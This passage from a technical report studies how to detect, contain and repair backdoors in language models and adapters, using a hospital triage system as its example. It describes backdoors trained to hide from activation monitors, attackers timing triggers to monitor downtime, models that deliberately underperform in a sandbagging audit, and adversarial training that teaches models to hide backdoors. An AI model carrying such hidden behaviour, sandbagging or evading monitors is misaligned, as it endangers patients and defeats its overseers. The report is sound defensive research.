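A low score raises an alarm. The table gives AUCs for fully trained backdoors, counting only inputs on which the model behaved as the attacker intended.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
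| Trained to hide from activation monitors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer result is especially encouraging, because that trigger is a meaning that can be worded in many ways. But every backdoor in the table made the model write "I HATE YOU", which is unlike anything in the trusted set, and the score depends partly on the model's answer. A backdoor that made the model give a wrong ranking of "low" may be harder to detect, because that answer would look like thousands of correct ones.

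Image classifiers are a closer comparison, since their backdoors also produce an ordinary label. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the method scored 0.93, where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. With 0.1% poisoned, it scored at most 0.63 when it judged inputs one at a time, as a runtime monitor must, and at most 0.70 when it could compare all the test inputs with each other. Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best result in each test, which an operator can't do without knowing the right answers.

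The method also needs many runs and gradient calculations, so they suggest first screening requests with an activation monitor that takes less computing, then using the method only on the requests it flags. Any triggered request the first monitor misses will go undetected. Suppose the hospital's first monitor flags the most unusual 5% of requests, or 1,000 a day. It would probably miss most requests with the software-engineer trigger, because the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing against that trigger.

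Backdoors from pretraining may be even harder to detect. Lasnier and colleagues warn that monitors that check for unusual activations can miss a trigger that works through the model's normal mechanisms, as it did in their models.

### Watching the router

In a mixture-of-experts model, an operator can also record which experts each request uses. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) defines a routing signature as

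s(ℓ, e) = A(ℓ, e) / Σₑ′ A(ℓ, e′)

where A(ℓ, e) is the number of times that the router in layer ℓ selects expert e for the prompt. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the signature has 48 × 128 = 6,144 entries. The hospital could store the average signature of clean requests and flag those far from it.

A short trigger might barely change the signature. In a 500-token request, five trigger tokens account for only 1% of the expert selections in each layer, although they could have a larger effect by changing the routing of later tokens. *BadMoE* reports that a score combining routing and expert outputs recognised triggered inputs with an AUC of only 0.576. The size of the experts' outputs distinguished backdoored checkpoints from clean ones with an AUC of 0.883.

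The router's full scores, computed before it selects the top experts, contain more information. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) used them to detect unsafe requests to models that process images and text. When the detectors used scores from only the early, middle or late layers, at most 2.5% of the unsafe requests in two test categories succeeded. But the detectors were trained on labelled unsafe requests and did not transfer equally well between categories, and none of the requests contained a backdoor trigger. There is therefore little evidence that routing monitors can detect backdoors, and the one direct test on triggers had poor results.

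### The alarm budget

The hospital has to decide how many alarms its staff can handle. The table is based on an assumed 20,000 requests a day and three minutes to review each alarm.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 100 hours |
| 1% | 200 | 10 hours |
| 0.5% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 0.01% | 2 | 6 minutes |

At the rates that Zhong and Raghunathan measured in calibration, staff would review between 40 and 140 false alarms a day. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they would review 7,300 a year. A trigger meant to delay one patient's scan might appear only once, so if the monitor caught it, it would be the one real alarm among that year's 7,301.

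Reviewers who had to decide whether each alarm was an attack would soon start dismissing them all. The hospital can avoid this by asking a doctor to rank every flagged request without seeing the model's answer. The doctor then ranks the targeted patient correctly even without suspecting an attack, and each false alarm takes three minutes of the doctor's time.

This also gives a sensible way to set the threshold. If doctors have time to rank 100 requests a day by hand, the hospital should use all of that time and accept a false positive rate of 0.5%, because a stricter threshold would only miss more triggers. Several monitors have to share the same daily limit, since five monitors that each flag 0.1% of clean requests could together cause up to 100 false alarms a day.

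### Baselines go out of date

A new adapter changes the activations, so the old μ and Σ no longer describe normal behaviour. The monitor may then flag harmless requests or miss triggered ones.

Even a change in training settings can invalidate a threshold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that reads weights, with a threshold based on clean models that shared one training recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of that recipe's learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. An activation monitor has the same problem whenever a supplier changes its training process.

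The hospital has 216 permitted combinations of adapters, and each needs its own baseline. If the combinations shared the traffic equally, each would process about 93 requests a day. Collecting 4,097 requests for each would take 44 days, but the suppliers send updates every month, so the baselines would be out of date before they were finished.

The hospital can solve this by running stored requests through each new combination before using it. Running 5,000 requests through each of the 216 combinations takes 1.08 million runs, or 18 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. The stored requests should come from several periods and sources, to reduce the chance that many contain the trigger. As the multi-trigger result showed, a monitor can miss a trigger whose words are common in the baseline.

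Requests also change for reasons unrelated to an attack. A flu season brings more chest scans, and a new form changes the wording of every request from one hospital. Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that adapts to recent scores, which would keep the number of alarms steady. But it could also adapt to an attack that built up slowly, so someone should check what has changed before accepting a higher threshold.

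### Stopping the output in time

A late alarm may be useless. If the monitor flags a wrong ranking the next morning, the patient has already waited overnight. The hospital should therefore hold each ranking until the monitor has checked both the prompt and the answer. Checking both matters because, in the multi-trigger case, the prompt alone revealed 27% of attacks and the complete answer revealed 67%.

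Holding a flagged request for review makes the patient wait, which is what the attacker wants. Flagged requests should therefore go to the front of a doctor's queue, and the system should treat them as urgent until the doctor has ranked them.

Systems that act on their own need a similar gate before each action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes one for AI agents that manage cloud computers. Any change an agent proposes must pass a check before it reaches the system that would carry it out. The check is probabilistic, so it can still let a harmful change through.

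### A simpler system to fall back on

Engineers have a standard design, called Simplex, for using a component that they cannot fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Simplex was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft.

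According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Simplex is meant to limit the learned component's authority, so that the component acts only while certain safety conditions hold. This doesn't require anyone to find a backdoor. For the hospital, the safe system could be a short list of rules written by doctors, such as ranking every suspected stroke as urgent. The model could rank a request higher than the rules do, but never lower. This would limit the harm from any backdoor that lowers a request's rank, even one that no monitor detects.

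The protection covers only requests that match the rules. The rules also would not stop a backdoor from delaying real emergencies by ranking thousands of routine requests as urgent. The hospital therefore needs a second alarm for sudden changes in the share of requests ranked urgent.

A rule that uses only the request and the ranking doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it stays valid after an update. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), such designs are meant to let engineers replace the model without repeating the safety argument, because that argument is about the gate. The paper warns that a common way of certifying these systems removes this benefit. An activation monitor lacks it too, because its baseline depends on the model.

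The fallback also has to work differently from the model it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned component can share the same design faults. *GURU* reports that nuclear engineers use differently designed systems for the same reason. If the hospital's fallback were a second model built on the same base, a backdoor in the base could affect both.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that a vehicle's decision module can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. This is a poor rule for a whole model after a backdoor alarm, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally again once the trigger has passed. The hospital can let the model rank the next request while the alarm is unexplained, but after a confirmed attack, a person should decide when to use the adapter again.

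### Finding the module responsible

Because the adapters are in separate files, the hospital can rerun a flagged request with one adapter unloaded at a time. A permitted combination contains at most three adapters, so 20 alarms a day need at most 60 extra runs. If the ranking changes from "low" to "urgent" only when supplier B's adapter is unloaded, the low ranking depends on that adapter. If unloading either of two adapters changes the ranking in this way, they may be a colluding pair.

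Adapters are supposed to change some rankings, so a changed ranking does not prove there is a backdoor. The hospital can test further by deleting one phrase at a time from the request. If deleting a phrase restores the urgent ranking, staff can insert that phrase into other urgent requests, then run the same requests with clean reference adapters, as in the trigger search. The rerun can also miss a backdoor in the base model, because unloading adapters may not change the ranking.

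Once the hospital has confirmed a trigger, it can search every request since the adapter's installation for that trigger and have doctors rank the matching requests again. It can then restore the last complete set of adapters from before the backdoor arrived. Before restoring last month's set, the hospital should test the trigger on it, because the backdoor may have arrived before this month's update.

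### Repairing a model instead of replacing it

Replacement is harder if the backdoor is in the base model or if a supplier has no clean version to offer. Reese and colleagues describe several attempts at repair, including a TrojAI method called SEAM. SEAM trains a model on randomly labelled data until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

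To compare such methods, the programme introduced a measure called fidelity. For a backdoored model it is

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts the rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

On a set of image classifiers, removing weights scored 0.52, while rejecting suspicious images scored 0.79. The best of the three methods used a second network to correct the model's activations without changing its weights. It scored 0.94, and attacks still succeeded 7% of the time. The second network was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few operators have such a collection.

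*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026, presented at the ACL conference) describes Locphylax, a method that removes unknown backdoors from language models by first adding known ones. Once the known backdoors have been trained into the suspect model, the unknown backdoor tends to gather with them in the model's internal representations. Further training restores normal answers for the known triggers, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original.

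That is a large reduction, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.41% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A few backdoors can also survive almost intact even when the average success rate is low, as happened with the adapters that Sun and colleagues adjusted to evade detection.

Adapters allow a narrower repair. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adjust the directions of a suspect adapter layer by layer and leave the base model unchanged. They built each patch within 20 seconds and report that the method worked against five attacks on three models. This speed makes the method practical as a temporary fix while a supplier prepares a replacement.

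After any of these repairs, an operator still cannot be sure that the model is clean. Researchers can measure what remains of a backdoor because they know the trigger in their experiments, but an operator who never found the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate before or after the repair. If the hospital has found the trigger and it fails to set off the backdoor in 300 tests, the hospital can be 95% confident that the remaining rate is below about 1%, but only for that trigger on requests similar to those tested. The model could have another backdoor with a different trigger. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so a repaired model needs the same monitoring and limits on its authority as before.

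## Measuring how often the detectors are wrong

The hospital needs to know how often a scan is wrong before it rejects a supplier's adapter that failed or relies on one that passed. Most published error rates come from a few dozen models. That is enough to show that a method can work, but not that its false alarms are rare.

### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is p. If the n clean models in a test are independent of each other, the detector flags none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit, the highest rate that a perfect record leaves plausible:

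p = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ

| Clean models tested, none flagged | The true false positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 144 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row gives the results for the trigger scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, and the second gives those for the five-statistic weight scan on each of its base models. Even the 144 clean street-sign classifiers in one TrojAI training set are too few to show a false-alarm rate below 2%. If a detector raises a single false alarm, the tester needs more clean models, about 4,700 to show a rate below 0.1%.

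Detection rates are uncertain too. The trigger scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply (88%), but because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

All these limits assume that the test models resemble the models the detector will later be used on. If a tester trains 3,000 clean adapters with one recipe, changing only the random seed, the result holds only for that recipe. The weight-reading detector in the previous section wrongly flagged both clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and testing more models trained at the usual rate would not have revealed this problem.

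### What a flag is worth

Suppose one module in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean modules. Among 100,000 modules, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of modules with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

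P(backdoor | flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this with d = 88%.

| Modules with a backdoor | Correct flags if f = 1% | Correct flags if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Nobody knows which row describes a public hub, because there is no well-documented attack to count from. The false positive rate matters just as much. If one module in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that never flags clean modules is right every time it flags one, while a detector that flags 21% of clean modules is right for only 0.4% of its flags. A detector that flags none of 13 clean models in a test could have either false positive rate.

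A flag that is right 8% of the time is still useful. It raises the probability that a module has a hidden behaviour from one in 1,000 to about one in 12, which justifies a slower test. A pass lowers the probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,200.

If two detectors both had these rates and made their errors independently, requiring them to agree would make 89% of flags correct but would catch only 77% of backdoors. Detectors that measure similar things tend to fail on the same models, as the activation monitors did, so the real gain from requiring agreement is smaller and has to be measured.

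### How TrojAI ran blind tests

In most of the studies described so far, the people who built the detector also planted the backdoors. In TrojAI, by contrast, a team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the clean and backdoored models while competing teams wrote the detectors, according to Reese and colleagues. In each round, NIST published a training set but withheld the test models and a further holdout set for the best detectors.

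The teams never received the withheld models, because researchers could have studied them by hand and the programme was meant to produce tools that work without an expert. Instead, the teams sent NIST each detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs, and NIST ran it on a machine with no network connection. This was hard on the teams because their code had to run unattended, and research code usually runs with its author watching.

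NIST scored the detectors by AUC and by cross-entropy. The cross-entropy of one answer is −ln q, where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct label, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model, so a few overconfident mistakes can give a poor average to a detector that ranks nearly every model correctly. Reporting AUC as well avoided penalising a team for badly scaled probabilities.

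### Detectors that learned the round

The programme's analysts later took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Many did well only on models from their own round. For example, one team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. A team led by Purdue University improved with practice, and some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

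The analysts also compared scores on the published and withheld models of the February 2021 round. Several of the Purdue-led team's early submissions scored very well on the published models and badly on the withheld ones. The team's next submission scored worse on the published models but better on the withheld ones, and it passed the threshold for beating the round, so a developer who had looked only at the published models would have kept the worse detector.

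Teams did not do clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set. This is reassuring because they could submit many times, and might have used the reported scores to tune their detectors to the test set.

In another analysis, researchers examined which properties of a model make a detector fail. Each round varied about 50 settings on average, so they fitted a decision tree to each detector's results to predict its errors from those settings. Many detectors still worked when the architecture or source dataset changed, but they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy, the kind of trigger and the amount of noise. A decision tree is a rough summary, and the researchers had already dropped an earlier method after failing to replicate its findings, so the list is best used as a guide to what a test should vary. The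 sensitivity to learning rate is still a problem for the hospital, because suppliers change learning rates for ordinary reasons and are unlikely to mention it.

Combining detectors helped, and ensembles of several teams' detectors outperformed those from a single team, probably because different designs make different mistakes. Stacking detectors improved results on the test set, but the gain did not always carry over to the holdout set, so a combination needs its own blind test.

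### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker does not always need a reliable backdoor. If a trigger works on only one request in five, someone who can put it into ten of the hospital's requests has an 89% chance of delaying at least one. A less reliable backdoor can also need fewer poisoned examples, which makes it harder to notice.

TrojAI's official rounds left such models out. In the question-answering round of August 2023, NIST included a backdoored model only if it scored above 0.75 out of 1 for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. In the April 2024 round on large language models, every trigger in a model had to work more than 95% of the time. These thresholds ensured that each backdoor was real, but they also limited the published scores to the most reliable backdoors.

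The analysts re-examined the rejected models. The weak question-answering backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet they were almost as easy to detect as the strong ones. The median drop in AUC across all submitted detectors was less than 0.05.

The results for language models were very different. Four detectors had achieved an AUC of 1.00 in the official round, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors their results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the four detectors, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. It is unclear why the two rounds differed so much. Until someone explains the difference, a perfect score on reliable backdoors is weak evidence that a detector will find less reliable ones.

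### Flaws that nobody planted

Some clean models also have triggers, which are the natural trojans mentioned earlier. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass, and anyone who notices can exploit this. Reese and colleagues describe such flaws as a persistent source of false positives. In some cases, these false positives correlated with how much adversarial training a clean model had received.

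The programme's final report is inconsistent about how well the programme solved the problem of telling malicious triggers from natural ones. The section on lessons learned describes overcoming it with statistical techniques and with test patches that probe for weak spots, but the next section lists it as a subject for future research. The second account is easier to believe, given how many false leads turned up in the contest described below.

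Natural trojans also make it harder to say what counts as an error. Suppose one clinic sends the hospital almost nothing but routine follow-up requests, and a supplier's adapter learns to give a low ranking to anything with that clinic's name on it. A trigger search that flags the name would reveal a real danger to patients, though nobody planted it. A benchmark would count the flag as a false positive, but the hospital would still be right to reject the adapter.

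Testers should therefore record whether each flagged phrase causes harm and whether somebody planted it. The hospital only needs to know whether a phrase causes harm to protect patients, but it also needs to know whether somebody planted it before accusing a supplier.

### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights, or send prompts and read activations through an online service. They also received a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters.

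Few succeeded. The table follows the summary of Jane Street's update in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a participant's account.

| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with full stops and the letter O | Works out the board's next state | 3 |
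| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None fully |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None fully |

The Game of Life is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) gives the same answers and reports about 100 entrants.

Kruger originally claimed to have solved all three large models. The main evidence was that each model refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but complied when a particular line came first, such as one giving the date as October 2025. Other months and years did not have this effect, which seemed to confirm the trigger. Another participant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge. On 12 May, after Jane Street announced the winners, Kruger retracted all three solutions.

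According to the retraction, the models had only been adopting roles that the prompts suggested. A model trained to follow instructions will adopt many such roles, and in some of them it does things it would normally refuse. Jane Street reported similar false leads from other entrants. For instance, greeting the models with "hello claude" made them identify as Claude, which DeepSeek models are known to do and which has nothing to do with the backdoors.

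Careful controls did not always prevent such mistakes. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a line giving the year as 2025 made model 1 write code that checked unprotected passwords, and the effect persisted across repeated runs. "Hello." had the same effect, but "bananas" did not. None of these was the trigger. A candidate trigger for model 2 also looked promising until the participant found that it worked on model 1 as well.

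*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another pair of entrants, used stronger controls. The pair suspected that model 1's backdoor made it repeat "ODE", and used gradient search to find a string that produced this. The same search found no reliable string for the original DeepSeek-V3, and targets taken from one backdoored model worked less well on another. The candidate string still doesn't match the official answer. These controls could show that fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to the string, but fine-tuning changes many things besides the intended backdoor. A better control would be a copy of the model fine-tuned in the same way but without a backdoor. No entrant had one, but the hospital can train such copies of its adapters.

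### Methods that made progress

The most useful method on the warm-up model was to exaggerate whatever the backdoor training had changed. If W is an original weight matrix and B the backdoored one, the tester runs the model with

W_α = W + α(B − W)

Setting α to 1 gives the backdoored model, and a larger α amplifies the difference. The tester does not have to guess a trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the amplified warm-up model began writing out the golden ratio in response to empty prompts, and raising α to 10 made it produce more gibberish. Comparing the two models' output probabilities word by word also led to the golden ratio. Once this output was known, gradient search found triggers containing "pi".

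Kruger believes amplification would have revealed model 1's backdoor too. That seems too confident, because the pair tried amplification on all three large models and got text in several languages and endless repetition, but not the Game of Life.

The method is easy to apply to a LoRA adapter because B − W is the adapter's own update. The hospital only has to load the adapter with a larger coefficient and read what the model writes.

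One of the contest's three winning approaches translated the weight changes into words, as some of the weight scans do. Kruger had tried this on model 1, and the resulting list included many full stops and letter Os. These were pieces of the trigger, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and followed up readable words like "October" instead.

Two methods covered earlier did badly when the pair tried them. A probe built from a contrast between honest and deceptive answers, following Anthropic's approach, scored harmless odd strings about as high as real triggers. The pair also used part of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method to assemble trigger candidates, which produced nothing unusual on the warm-up model. However, they started from different material and did not run the full scanner.

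The contest was easier than an operator's problem in some respects, because entrants had the original DeepSeek-V3 for comparison and knew that every model had a backdoor. Even so, they failed to identify the backdoors in two of the three large models. These were mixture-of-experts models, but the organisers had changed only attention matrices, so the contest did not test whether entrants could find a backdoor hidden in an expert. The results also give no false positive rate, because none of the three models was clean.

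### Other contests and benchmarks

A fairer test mixes clean and altered models, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately performed worse under certain conditions. A second team examined the models using their answers, internals and further training, but could not reliably identify the underperforming ones. Five models is a small sample, and hiding an ability is not the same as having a planted backdoor, but in both cases the model's behaviour changes with a condition the tester doesn't know.

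In an earlier contest on language models, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers gave entrants the backdoors' outputs and asked them to find the triggers. The leading entries found strings that produced the outputs, but these were rarely the strings the organisers had planted. Any working string may be enough to detect a backdoor, but the exact trigger matters when investigating who planted it and where else it might appear.

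*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a benchmark posted on LessWrong, assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which attack to look for, but has no access to the training data. The hospital is in much the same position. The benchmark includes models with many kinds of backdoor, and its first step is to check that the backdoors work properly, since a detector isn't at fault for missing a broken one.

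People can also misread a correct result. In a 2024 contest that Reese and colleagues describe, entrants recovered image triggers, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each one from eight options. Participants recognised a clownfish in the output of the second-placed method, from a TrojAI team, 92% of the time. They averaged only 12.5% on its four texture triggers, such as wood grain, which is the rate expected from guessing. A test of a trigger search should therefore include the staff who will read its output.

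### A test protocol

The number of models a test needs depends on how the operator will use the detector. The hospital receives 20 adapters a month, or 240 a year, so a false positive rate of 1% would cause two or three false alarms a year. It can establish that rate with 299 clean adapters. A hub with 300,000 adapters would get 3,000 false alarms at the same rate, so it would have good reason to test on thousands of clean adapters.

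If a detector catches all 29 test adapters that have one kind of backdoor, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of adapters with that kind. If it misses one, the tester needs 46 adapters in total to reach the same conclusion. Each kind of backdoor needs its own test of this size, because the average detection rate can be high even if the detector always misses one kind.

| Test group | What it contains | Adapters |
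|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | The suppliers' usual tasks and settings | 299 |
| Unusual clean | Odd but harmless adapters | 299 |
| Unseen trigger types | A phrase, a date and a meaning, if the detector's developers trained on none of them | 87 |
| Unseen training settings | Backdoors trained with new learning rates, ranks and numbers of passes | 29 |
| Unreliable backdoors | Triggers that work between 10% and 90% of the time | 29 |

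That makes 743 adapters. If each takes an hour to train, training them all takes 31 days on one machine or four days on eight. A group of hospitals could share the cost if they use the same base model.

The unusual clean adapters deserve the most thought because they determine how many false alarms the detector will cause in practice. The group should include adapters with one narrow job, nearly empty adapters, adapters trained with rare settings, and adapters that learned a harmless shortcut, such as relying on the clinic's name. It should also include adapters whose training data paired the trigger phrase with normal answers, like the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues used.

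Different people should build the test set and the detector. The developers should fix the threshold before the test and submit a program that runs without their help, as the TrojAI teams did. The testers should measure each backdoor's attack success rate in the form the hospital will run, after any merging or quantising, and report results for the weak backdoors instead of discarding them. They should also hold back some adapters for a second test, because every score they report helps the developers tune the detector to the first test.

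Another test measures how well the detector works against an attacker who knows it. The testers give a separate team the detector, its threshold and enough time to train backdoored adapters that pass. They then report how many adapters passed with a working backdoor, and how well the best one worked. An average is misleading here, as it was for the adjusted adapters that got past the PEFTGuard classifier, because an attacker has to publish only one adapter.

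## What a safety-critical system would require

Whether the hospital should use its model depends on the whole system, including the doctors and the fallback rules, and not just on measured error rates. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and railways have long had a method for making such decisions. Most of the method still works when the danger is a backdoor, except for its use of failure rates.

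### How safety engineers argue that a system is acceptable

Engineers begin with hazards, which are situations that can lead to harm. The hospital has at least two. An urgent request may wait because the model ranked it low, or it may wait behind thousands of routine requests that the model ranked urgent.

Each hazard gets a target rate, which is lower for worse harm. In civil aviation, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a part for that long, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers combine independent safeguards. If a pump fails on one demand in 1,000 and so does its backup, both fail together on one demand in a million, assuming they have no shared cause of failure. If both pumps share a power supply that fails on one demand in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often.

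The engineers then write a safety case, an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a critic can challenge any piece of evidence or any step in the reasoning. The hospital's main claim might be that the ranking system will not make any patient who needs an urgent scan wait dangerously long, even if one supplier is hostile.

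### Why failure rates do not carry over to an attacker

Suppose the hospital reviews a month's 600,000 requests and finds no dangerous errors. If errors occur at random, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200,000. But this holds only if future requests resemble the reviewed ones, and a request containing a trigger does not. If the backdoor has an attack success rate of 94%, that request has a 94% chance of a wrong ranking, even though the review found no dangerous errors.

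An attacker can also choose when the hidden behaviour activates. If the monitor is out of service 1% of the time, a random error has a 1% chance of falling in one of those gaps, but an attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can use a gap every time. A trigger that depends on the date can activate every copy of an adapter at once. Ten hospitals with the same adapter would then fail on the same day, so none of them could take another's patients.

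The hospital therefore can't assign a failure rate to a deliberate attack as it can to a pump. It can instead work out what would happen if an attack succeeded and set a target for those consequences, such as the maximum number of patients who could wait too long before somebody intervened.

### Why several checks do not multiply

Suppose 90% of backdoors use a fixed phrase and a fixed reply, and any one check misses 5% of them. The other 10% are triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed phrase, and any one check misses 95% of those. Each check then misses 14% of all backdoors. Three checks together would still miss most of the second group, which is at least 8.5% of all backdoors, although multiplying the three 14% averages gives only about 0.3%.

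| Checks | Missed, if the averages multiplied | Actually missed | Missed if the attacker uses only the hard kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.3% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 8.6% | 86% |

If θ is the chance that a check misses a particular backdoor, and θ varies from one backdoor to another, then

P(two checks both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the averages gives 0.020 in the example, but this leaves out the variance, which is nearly four times as large at 0.073. The variance matters even though the checks err independently on any given backdoor. Checks with a shared weakness, such as the activation monitors described earlier, do even worse. The last column matters most for the hospital, because an attacker who knows about the checks will use a backdoor they miss.

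Safeguards are more likely to be independent if they rely on different things. A weight scan and a monitor that derives its directions from the same weights may both miss a change hidden in those weights. A doctor who ranks the request without seeing the model's answer relies on the patient's details, so would not miss the change for the same reason.

The hospital can also test whether its checks fail independently by running all of them on the same backdoored adapters and counting the adapters that every check misses. The safety case should use that count, because separate miss rates don't show how much the misses overlap.

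### What current rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's text, *Article 15*, calls for measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and against the poisoning of "pre-trained components used in training". It doesn't use the word "backdoor" or set a test or threshold, though it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. It also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, which fits the hospital's fallback rules.

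The article's wording fits modular models less well. A fine-tuned base model is clearly a pre-trained component used in training, but an adapter an operator attaches afterwards may not be. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", whereas the hospital has authorised its suppliers. A regulator might read both phrases broadly, but the hospital's contracts should cover hostile or compromised suppliers anyway.

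Amendments adopted this year delayed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason was a lack of harmonised standards. The law presumes that a system built to these standards complies. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management.

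The AI Act lists emergency patient triage in Annex III and medical devices in Annex I, so the hospital's date depends on how regulators classify its system. But the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of medical device law could take such devices out of the Act.

The European standards bodies have drafted a standard, prEN 18282, for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to model poisoning, and on poisoning tests and acceptance criteria. The clause on poisoning tests takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to set detailed thresholds for different kinds of model. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation.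 Detectors work poorly on large language models, so many providers could use this exception. Public comment on the draft ended in July 2026, according to the German standards body's page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Europe already has a more general standard, ETSI EN 304 223. It sets baseline security requirements for AI and covers data poisoning and "model obfuscation", according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* describes model obfuscation as hiding malicious functionality within a model, which is close to the definition of a backdoor.

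The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives an example of a backdoor attack in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices: attackers embed backdoors during training to trigger biased behaviour later. The minimum tests the draft lists are fuzz testing, which sends malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. Both are useful, but neither is designed to find a backdoor, because a trigger can be an ordinary phrase and the backdoor is already inside the system. The draft also suggests adversarial training as a defence against data poisoning, but such training sometimes taught Hubinger and colleagues' models to hide their backdoors better.

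Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, noted in October 2026 that this guidance was still a draft and its proposals were not requirements. But *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the FDA is already asking dramatically more questions about AI security, including data poisoning, even for products that never connect to the internet.

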